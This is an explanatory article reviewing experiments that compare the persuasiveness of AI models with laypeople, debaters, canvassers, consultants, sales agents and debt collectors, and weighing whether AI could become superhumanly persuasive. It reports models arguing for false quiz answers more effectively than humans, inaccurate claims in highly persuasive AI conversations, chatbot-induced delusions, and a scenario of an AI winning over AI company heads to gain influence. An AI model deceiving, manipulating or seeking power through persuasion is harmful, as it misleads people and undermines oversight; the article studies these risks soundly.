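If the debaters and the AI spoke instead of writing, the difference in throughput would nearly disappear. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater would need two minutes to say as much as the AI wrote in one message, and could say more than four times as much in 95 seconds as the debaters typed. The AI would have to speak slowly enough for listeners to follow, so it could not deliver its 294 words in less than a second. A fast talker with a perfect memory for statistics would still have an advantage. Meeting face to face might also help the human, through rapport and the speaker's standing, but the researchers point out that the evidence for such benefits is modest. Video has had only slightly more effect than text in political messages, and attentive listening did not make canvassers more persuasive on video calls.

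The persuaders and persuadees were strangers, so the results may not apply to messages from friends or doctors. The persuadees had also agreed to hold a conversation and earned about £12 an hour. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Because the experiment paid persuadees to take part, it didn't test how well humans or AI systems can get people's attention.

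### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment used a task closer to the canvassers' usual work. Eighteen canvassers from the company AppcoUK tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children, for which the company had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each persuadee decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

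The AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with a control group that had chatted about something else. The canvassers increased them by 6.6 points. The widely repeated claim that the AI was "nearly 3x" as effective comes from the June version, which put the effects at 17.2 and 6.4 points. By the November figures given above, the AI was slightly more than three times as effective.

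The difference between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable than the ratio. In the June analysis, the canvassers' effect had a 95% range from zero to 12.8 points, so the AI might have been only somewhat better or many times better. But it clearly raised more money, by 10.8 points, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1. Most of the advantage came from larger gifts. The average gift among people who gave was about 13 pence higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher.

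This result partly answers the objection that the AI systems only changed what people said on a questionnaire. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstated it, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about giving. The canvassers' record supports this concern, since their company's Save the Children donors had given an average of about £36 each, from their own money rather than from a bonus that a researcher had just handed them. Canvassers on the street can also choose whom to approach and use their voice and manner, none of which was possible in a text chat. Linch guesses that AI persuasion in the broad sense, including building relationships and influencing large audiences, is still somewhere between the level of an average person and that of an average professional.

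Persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about the conversation, including those about tactics its instructions had not mentioned, such as getting people to plan how they would give. These ratings are weaker evidence than the donations, because people who gave more may have judged the conversation more favourably afterwards to justify their decision.

### Ten months later

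In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees back to give their views again. This was typically about ten months after the conversations with laypeople and debaters, and about five months after those with canvassers. The AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4.

The AI's effect was still larger, but it had shrunk by more than four fifths, and the humans' effect had nearly disappeared. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much participants gave. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, and people who accept a follow-up invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Still, the decline is so large that much of the effect on the first ratings was probably temporary, perhaps because the arguments were still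 fresh in people's minds.

In ordinary life, the other things a person hears over the following months can also weaken the effect of one conversation, so the later figures may be a better guide to lasting influence. Effects this small make it even harder to measure how much human persuaders differ. If an average person's conversation leaves an effect of 0.4 points and someone twice as good leaves 0.8, each would have to hold about 40,000 conversations before a researcher could reliably tell them apart.

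## Other comparisons of AI systems with human persuaders

The size of the AI systems' lead in that experiment depended on which humans they were compared with. Most other studies used people from only one part of the range of human persuasive skill.

### Whoever was available

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, with ordinary participants in an online study. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about the participant. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites an early version of this study as finding that GPT-4 had an 81.7% advantage over humans when it had those details. The figure refers to odds, so if a human had an even chance of increasing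 someone's agreement, GPT-4's chance would be about 65%.

An AI can beat the average participant and still be within the ordinary human range, because the best of a hundred laypeople probably has 1.5 to 2 times the average layperson's effect. The participants also may not have tried very hard. Schoenegger and colleagues note that earlier experiments often paid human persuaders nothing for succeeding, or as little as 50 cents.

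### Laypeople competing for a bonus

Schoenegger and colleagues therefore offered money in a study of 1,242 Americans, recruited in February 2025. Some participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the true answer with an invented one, and others were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A comparison group took the quiz alone.

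Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most persuasive of about 350 human persuaders earned another £10. The most accurate quiz takers also won bonuses, which gave quiz takers a reason to ignore bad advice. The results below come from the latest version of the paper, revised in 2026.

| | Correct answers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz taken alone | 70.2% | – |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
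| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |

Claude's effect was about 1.6 times the human persuaders' effect when it argued for the truth and 1.9 times when it argued for a falsehood. The gap looks smaller on the paper's main measure, which is how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for. They did so 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. But software picked the persuader's side at random, so someone who ignored the chat would still have agreed with the persuader about half the time. Measured from 50%, Claude added 17.5 percentage points and the humans about 10.

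A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 found a smaller advantage. On the types of question that both experiments used, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first experiment because it reused that experiment's human results instead of randomly assigning new quiz takers to humans or DeepSeek.

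Claude's lead shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Its success fell mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice. This was not true of quiz takers with human partners. An AI that misleads people may therefore lose part of its advantage over a longer relationship.

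### Why Claude did better in the quiz

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, a fivefold difference close to the one between the AI systems and the elite debaters. However, Schoenegger and colleagues found the most consistent evidence for a different explanation, that Claude sounded more certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them.

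These words statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. The estimate for length was larger, at about 5 to 6.5 points, but much less certain. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody varied the wording or length at random, so confident words may have accompanied something else that persuaded people. DeepSeek used confident words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. The evidence for length is better, because the AI's lead disappeared when the experiment with debaters restricted its length and speed.

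### The spread among the quiz persuaders

The quiz also provides a little evidence about how much people differ in persuasiveness. Each human persuader had only one partner, so a good score could reflect skill or an unusually trusting quiz taker. But Claude was the same persuader in every conversation, so the variation in its results shows roughly how much scores vary because of quiz takers and chance.

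The share of answers that matched the persuader's target had a standard deviation of 20.2 points among Claude's partners and 19.4 points among the humans' partners. If the humans had differed greatly in skill, the second figure should have been larger than the first. This comparison assumes that quiz takers' responses to an AI vary as much as their responses to a person. Even if that holds, a rough calculation suggests the comparison could have missed a true spread of about 6 points between persuaders, which would give the best of a hundred people about 2.5 times the average effect.

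### Political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against eight American political consultants in late 2023. The consultants wrote 18 short messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length for the same positions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,955 Americans to read either one message on each issue or no messages, and then asked for their views.

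GPT-4's messages were ahead by about 3 points when they argued for a position and 2 points when they argued against one. Nearly all of the lead came from messages supporting right-leaning positions. GPT-4 was ahead by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged and 3.4 points when arguing for deportations. On the three left-leaning positions, the differences were at most 1.5 points and could all have been due to chance.

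All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were of normal length, so they didn't obviously put in less effort, but they may be worse at arguing for things they don't believe. The left-leaning messages are probably the fairer test, and GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well on those.

This near-equal performance is weak evidence about the limits of expertise. The researchers suggest that consultants may be unused to writing messages of this kind, and that they normally work in teams and spend weeks or months on a campaign, but the researchers tested neither explanation. The experiment included no messages from amateurs, so it can't show whether the consultants were any better than the public. The result is compatible with the finding that political professionals are no better than other people at predicting which messages will persuade.

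It is also not a good guide to current AI, because GPT-4 is several generations old. But the format may have mattered as much as the model's age. The messages were of equal length and there was no conversation, so GPT-4 could not gain an advantage by writing more.

### Sales calls

Companies have compared AI and human persuaders in phone calls where money is at stake. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a person. A later paper on debt collection describes the product as an attractive loan renewal. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told it was a chatbot.

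The proficient workers must therefore have sold about four times as much as the inexperienced ones, a far wider gap than the 48% between call-centre agents at the 25th and 75th percentiles. But the two groups differed in experience, so the gap doesn't measure natural talent. A chatbot built years before today's language models equalled the proficient workers by following a fixed structure, which suggests that much of what the beginners lacked could be written into a script.

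Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by 79.7%. That would leave it selling about a fifth as much as a proficient worker and slightly less than a beginner. Customers were randomly assigned to different kinds of disclosure, so this is good evidence that knowing the caller was a chatbot caused the fall. Some customers were told later, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher. Later disclosure reduced purchases less. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

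People don't always discount a machine this heavily. In the quiz, 91% of Claude's partners identified it as an AI, and it still outperformed humans. People may care less about the source of advice when answering a trivia question than when deciding whether to take out a loan, but neither study tested this.

### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that human callers were better than an AI system at getting late borrowers to repay a Chinese online lender. The AI had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script. The company randomly assigned some of its larger debts either to human callers throughout or to the AI for the first four days.

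On the first day of calls, humans collected about 27% of the overdue amount and the AI about 18%. By the fourth day, the gap had grown from 9 to 12 percentage points. It shrank quickly once humans took over the AI's cases, but was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

Some borrowers would have paid without a call, so the humans' effect on the first day was probably more than 1.5 times the AI's. The exact ratio can't be calculated because the experiment had no group of borrowers who weren't called.

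The human callers differed much less from one another. Those who had been in the job for more than four months collected 1.1 points more on the first day than newer colleagues, or about 4% more. The company assigned borrowers to callers at random, so the senior callers didn't have easier cases. But at certain times of day a different caller could take the call, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups, and averages by experience are weak evidence about the best individual.

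### Why the human callers collected more

Choi and colleagues examined several possible reasons for the AI's poor results.

| Possible reason | How they examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers hung up on the AI | Compared how many calls ended within 10 seconds | Almost no difference |
| Humans called borrowers' relatives and colleagues | Looked at a period when neither humans nor the AI did so in the first days | The AI was still 9 points behind |
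| Humans called more often | Compared borrowers randomly assigned to callers with different habits | Shorter gaps between calls explained about 1.7 of the 9 points |
| Promises to a human felt more binding | Compared repayments after borrowers had or hadn't promised to pay | Consistent with this, but borrowers chose whether to promise |

Borrowers who answered the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who answered a human. Those who did promise were also less likely to keep their word. Borrowers who made a promise to a human were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human without promising, but with the AI the difference was 13 points. A promise to a person may create a stronger sense of obligation, or the humans may have been better at getting promises from people who could be talked into paying. To separate these explanations, researchers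 would have to vary who receives the promise while keeping the conversation the same.

Choi and colleagues did not vary the voice either. They cite Laudenbach and Siegel, who found that bank agents with more likeable voices were especially effective at getting late borrowers to repay. The AI's synthetic voice may have put people off, but its conversations were also about half a minute shorter than the humans', which suggests that it handled complicated replies badly.

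The human callers were also strangers to the borrowers, so an existing relationship can't explain the gap on the first day, though it may matter elsewhere. In an experiment by Karlan and colleagues, text reminders improved repayment only if they named the bank manager who had served the client. Naming the manager could thus give automated messages some of the manager's influence.

The age of the technology is a more likely explanation. The company upgraded its AI several times during the study and randomly assigned cases to the old or new version. The biggest improvement raised collections over the first four days of calls by 3 points, a quarter of the average gap. But it had no detectable effect on the lasting damage, so better speech recognition may not remove every disadvantage of AI callers.

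Voice systems have since become much more capable. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that job applicants interviewed by AI voice agents were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, and that the people hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant. This suggests that AI can now hold useful spoken conversations at work, but interviewers mostly gather information and rarely have to persuade a reluctant person to pay. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Salesman*, studied telemarketing, which is closer to persuasion, and built a system that outperformed other AI models. That result doesn't show whether the system could outsell a human beginner or the best person in a call centre.

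## What the human range implies for persuasion beyond it

On the same task under the same conditions, the best group of people has about twice the effect of the worst, and AI systems have already surpassed the best group. Some people conclude that a much better persuader could convince an audience of almost anything. Others think the best humans are already close to the limit of what talking can achieve.

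People who disagree about whether AI could be superhumanly persuasive are often arguing about different claims. The weakest claim is that an AI can beat every person at a given task, such as changing a stranger's view of a policy in a short text chat. A stronger claim is that it can change most people's minds on matters they care about, such as which party to vote for or whether to leave a religion. The strongest is that it can make anyone do anything, including things that would ruin or kill them.

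Evidence about human persuaders bears most directly on the modest claim, because it shows what an AI has to beat. It bears on the bolder claim only indirectly. Canvassers have almost no effect on how people vote in general elections, which shows that changing votes is hard for people, but a better persuader might still do it. The human studies provide almost no evidence about compelling people, since none of them tested anything like it.

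### The best of eight billion people

To beat every person at a task, an AI has to beat the most persuasive person alive, and nobody has tested that person. The extrapolation that follows goes well beyond anything Hackenburg and colleagues calculated. Their random laypeople had an average effect of 4.7 points. On a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. If laypeople differ by the pooled estimate of 0.7 points, the best of them all would have an effect of

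**4.7 + 6.4 × 0.7 = 9.2 points**

If the spread among human persuaders is 1.4 points, the best one on Earth would score 13.7, almost the same as the AI systems' average of 13.9. The experiment could not reliably distinguish a spread of 0.7 from one of 1.4, so it can't show whether the AI systems are far ahead of everyone on Earth or level with the best human persuader.

The lower estimate can't be the human ceiling, because the average coached debater managed 9.7 points. The calculation describes unprepared people, and the most gifted of them would presumably also improve with practice.

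The answer also depends on the shape of the distribution. All the curves in the table below have an average of 4.7 points, and those in the same row have the same standard deviation.

| Spread among laypeople | Best of 8 billion, bell curve | Lognormal curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 pp | 9 pp | 12 pp | 20 pp |
| 1.4 pp | 14 pp | 29 pp | 36 pp |
| 2 pp | 18 pp | 59 pp | 49 pp |

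The experiment can't show which curve is right. Each random layperson held about eight conversations, so luck alone would move a person's average by about 7 points, which is enough to hide the differences between these curves in a group of 132. Some of the larger figures may be impossible. If persuadees start at an average of 50 on the 0–100 scale, the average would rise by only 50 points even if they all ended in complete agreement.

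Bell curves are often inaccurate this far from the average. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, grew to 2.72 metres because of an overactive pituitary gland. That is about 14 standard deviations above the average man, and if height followed a bell curve exactly, we would expect nobody that tall ever to have lived. An equally rare mental trait might produce an extraordinary persuader.

The AI systems' lead over the average layperson is about 9 points. With a spread of 0.7 points among people, that is 13 standard deviations, nearly as exceptional as Wadlow's height. If the average layperson moved someone from 40 to 45 on the attitude scale, the AI would move them from 40 to 54. The number of standard deviations is so large mainly because people differ so little in how persuasive they are. If they differed half as much, it would double even if the AI were no more persuasive.

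A modest average shift can still move many people from opposing a position to supporting it. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

### Do great persuaders prove that there is room above them?

People who expect very strong AI persuasion often begin with dictators, cult leaders and star salespeople. They argue that if a human brain can do what these people did, it would be a strange coincidence if the best human persuader so far had reached the limit of persuasion. An AI could start by imitating such people, then add wider knowledge and endless patience, and rehearse each conversation beforehand with simulated listeners.

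The historical part of this argument is weak, because famous speakers persuaded so many people largely by reaching huge audiences. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the dictators' example, because the AI systems beat coached debaters by about 4 points. It is therefore possible to be more persuasive than those debaters, though how much more is uncertain.

A cleverer version of the argument is that even excellent persuaders fail with many people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. If so, an AI that could be the right persuader for each listener would succeed far more often than any one human. The twin study gives this some support, because who negotiated with whom explained over a quarter of the variation in the money negotiators won.

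Experiments with personalised AI point the other way. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of tailoring conversations to each person, using their initial opinion, their reasons for it, and facts such as age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. If different people needed very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more. But an AI that had read years of someone's private messages would know much more about them than these models did.

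### Are listeners the limit?

Persuaders may have similar effects because listeners will change their views only so much, whoever is talking. If so, a more skilled persuader would gain almost nothing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention influential theories that predict hard psychological limits of this kind.

The canvassing experiments show that audiences matter a great deal, but a large difference between two audiences doesn't show that either moved as far as it could. A direct test is whether a different kind of persuader reaches the same limit. In the experiment with debaters, the AI systems moved people further than the humans did, and their lead was largest among persuadees who began less favourable to the position. A limit set by resistance should have appeared first in that group, yet the human debaters had not reached it.

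In other settings, listeners' resistance may well limit how much any persuader can achieve. Nobody has shown that an AI could triple a canvasser's effect in an American general election, but if one did, Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.58 percentage points would rise to about 1.7. That could decide a close race, but more than 98% of voters would vote as they would have anyway. An AI could therefore persuade better than any human and still not change most people's minds on matters they care about.

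### Limits that all people share

A narrow human range may instead mean that all people share the same limits. The best sprinters run 100 metres in just under 10 seconds and many fit amateurs take 14 or 15, but we can't tell from those times how fast a motorcycle can go. Similarly, all human persuaders type slowly, remember a limited number of facts and can think about only one reply at a time.

The AI lost its whole lead over the debaters when the researchers limited its throughput, which supports this explanation. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a theoretical paper, also supports it, arguing that the computing resources, natural or artificial, needed to produce persuasive messages are a key driver of the cost of persuasion. If so, people would tend to find messages of similar quality, because human brains have broadly similar resources, and a machine with more resources might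 find better ones.

But the constrained AI only tied with the debaters, which also counts against the idea that intelligence alone produces great persuaders. If the models had a much better understanding than the debaters of what makes people change their minds, they should have won even with short, slow messages.

Delivering even more text would be difficult. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply over an average of 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words in all. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes 8 minutes to read. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, including the time persuadees spent typing, so the AI could not have written twice as much unless people had talked for longer or skimmed. Delivering more text per minute can explain how AI passed the human range, but it probably can't take AI much further in a conversation of the same length.

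### What evolution has already done

One reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* objected that skill at persuasion has long affected people's chances of having children, whereas skill at mathematics mostly has not. Evolution should therefore have brought humans much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, so AI should take much longer to surpass humans at persuasion. The reader was not confident of this, partly because language models were already doing well on ChangeMyView.

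Evolution would have acted on listeners as well. People who were easily talked out of their food would have left fewer descendants, so listeners may have become more suspicious as persuaders became more skilful. That would make further gains in persuasion hard for anyone, including a machine.

However, evolution could only improve persuaders within the limits of a human brain and voice. It also prepared people to deal face to face with others they would meet again, which is very different from typing to a stranger about a policy like the two-child benefit cap. So even if humans are close to the best persuaders their biology allows, a system without those limits could be much more persuasive.

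In 71% of the human conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These are the skills that evolution would most plausibly have improved. Yet these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts, and the AI was still 6 points ahead of them.

This is a fair test only of text chats between strangers. Human debt collectors did much better on the telephone than a crude AI, and none of the studies described so far compared human and machine persuaders face to face. The evolutionary argument could still be right about persuasion within families, friendships or congregations.

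### How AI persuasion grows with size and training

AI persuasion is already beyond the tested human range in some settings, but the first evidence suggested that further improvement would be slow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that always does both can't become more persuasive that way.

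Conversation left more room for improvement. In the 2025 experiments, which compared many models and ways of using them, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much computation in training | +1.6 pp |
| 100 times as much | +3.2 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | +3.5 pp |
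| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | +2.3 pp |
| The same method, leading commercial models | +0.6 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp |
| Tailoring to the persuadee | +0.4 pp |

Each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, so every extra point requires more computation than the last. The leading models began at 10.6 points. If the trend continued, doubling that effect through size alone would take nearly seven tenfold increases, or about 4.6 million times as much computation. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had already refined in their own ways.

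What developers do after the main training matters more, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted which reply would persuade best, and this made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to copy 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. Some people doubt that such training can go far, because finding out whether an argument worked requires a real person, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof at once. Feedback from people did help, but it helped the best models least.

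The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Newer models may have improved somewhat. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, run in August and November 2025. In August, conversations with AI raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. This doesn't show that the AI argued better than a person, because a seven-turn conversation can convey far more than a video of a minute or less.

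The experiments are more useful for comparing AI models. Both included xAI's Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The table shows how far ahead of it other models were when arguing about the minimum wage.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, +3.2 pp | Claude Sonnet 4.5, +6.0 pp |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, −1.0 pp | GPT-5, +3.8 pp |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, +1.4 pp | Gemini 3, +2.9 pp |

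All three companies' models gained on Grok, but each gain could be due to chance. The task also changed between August, when the models argued only against a higher minimum wage, and November, when they argued against whatever the persuadee believed.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17 to 20 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20 to 11. The experiment with debaters used the instruction for all its models in the attitude studies. This may have made the OpenAI models less persuasive, so 13.9 points could understate how persuasive AI could already be.

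Older comparisons show no clear progress from one model family to the next. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, though it had only three to five studies of each. Increasing model size brings diminishing returns, while training and instructions bring larger but irregular gains. None of these experiments shows what would happen if a leading company trained its best model mainly to persuade.

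### How much a conversation can carry

Some sceptics on AI forums argue that even a vastly superior intelligence would have limited influence through text. They rank possible persuaders, from weakest to strongest, as a good car salesman, a charismatic leader, a leader who can tailor the message to each follower, something like a hypnotist, and a system with complete control over people's behaviour. They think the last is probably out of reach.

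One argument for limits on AI persuasion is that intelligence can't make up for every restriction. A brilliant chess program that starts with half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player, and an AI with 500 words to talk someone into murder may be similarly limited. Persuasion also often involves giving people something, such as money, affection or status, which an AI confined to a chat window can't easily provide. Prisoners seldom persuade their guards to release them, even though they have years to try.

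The prisoner example shows only that people of ordinary ability usually fail against guards who expect to be manipulated. Real AI systems may also be able to use far more than 500 words to persuade someone. They can talk to the same person every day and use voices and images, and some may have access to money or be able to hire people.

A more ambitious reply is that human brains might have weaknesses similar to those of AI models. Attackers with a copy of a model can sometimes construct an innocent-looking input that makes it produce whatever output they want. But nobody has a working copy of a particular person's brain to practise on, and a person notices strange attempts and can walk away.

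The limits of the channel are a good reason to doubt that an AI could compel anyone to do anything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade most people on important matters over months of conversation. They have no bearing on whether an AI can beat every human at a text task, because the humans use the same channel.

### Persuasion by finding good deals

A different argument is that AI could be extremely persuasive without any tricks. Often the easiest way to get people to do something is to find something that is good for them too and show them why. In this way, a powerful persuader resembles a market maker, a trader who profits by buying from sellers and selling to buyers.

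Lyndon Johnson, as Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, is the standard example of persuasion through bargaining. The post carried little formal power, but Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged exchanges of committee seats, votes and campaign money. Many senators disliked him but dealt with him because he could get them what they wanted. An AI that knew the wishes of millions of people could find far more of these bargains. On this view, an AI could become at least as persuasive as honest and useful argument allows, and that alone may be well above human ability.

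The evidence from sales partly supports this, since the best call-centre agents were good at learning what customers needed. But Johnson had seats and favours to hand out. An AI with nothing to trade could only point out opportunities that people had missed. Success at arranging trades would also reflect bargaining power as much as persuasion.

People must also be able to recognise a good offer. In the experiment with debaters, persuadees were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims they heard were false. If people can't tell honest advice from dishonest advice, honesty gives a persuader no immediate advantage. It might not be much of a handicap either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Over many dealings, an honest AI could also earn a reputation for honesty that a liar would lose.

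Accurate information also isn't enough when people don't want what is on offer. Most people already know that exercise is good for them, and many still prefer not to do it. An AI might influence most people on some matters they care about by finding good deals, but this can't explain how it would make someone act against everything they want.

Competition might keep any one AI from gaining too much power, because rivals could offer people better terms. But if one system stayed ahead, each person might reasonably accept its help, and together they might give it more power than they wanted.

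### Is a slight advantage enough?

*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be vastly more persuasive than people, because it could concentrate on a few important people. It could start with the heads of AI companies, whose products write software used everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. The essay also cites users who became deluded during long conversations with chatbots as evidence that AI can already strongly influence some people.

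Those cases show that some people are unusually vulnerable to persuasion. They are weak evidence of how well the same chatbots would persuade a wary executive, and the essay suggests that many of the people affected were mentally ill. It predicts that smarter models will affect more people, but gives no measurement of how quickly.

The plan also relies more on repeated attempts than on skill. Suppose a human schemer has a 5% chance of winning over any one powerful person and an AI has a 7% chance. If each tries 20 people independently, the human has a 64% chance of at least one success and the AI has a 77% chance. The human could reach 77% by trying nine more people. In reality the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people warn each other. Winning over an executive is also only a first step, since boards, employees and governments can push back, as the essayist's friend argued.

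A slight advantage matters more in a direct contest. A debater who wins over six listeners for every five a rival wins over can win nearly every debate, and a small difference in persuasion can likewise decide an election, a lawsuit or a vote in parliament. A few points may be enough if only one side has the better AI, but the advantage may cancel out if both sides have it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.
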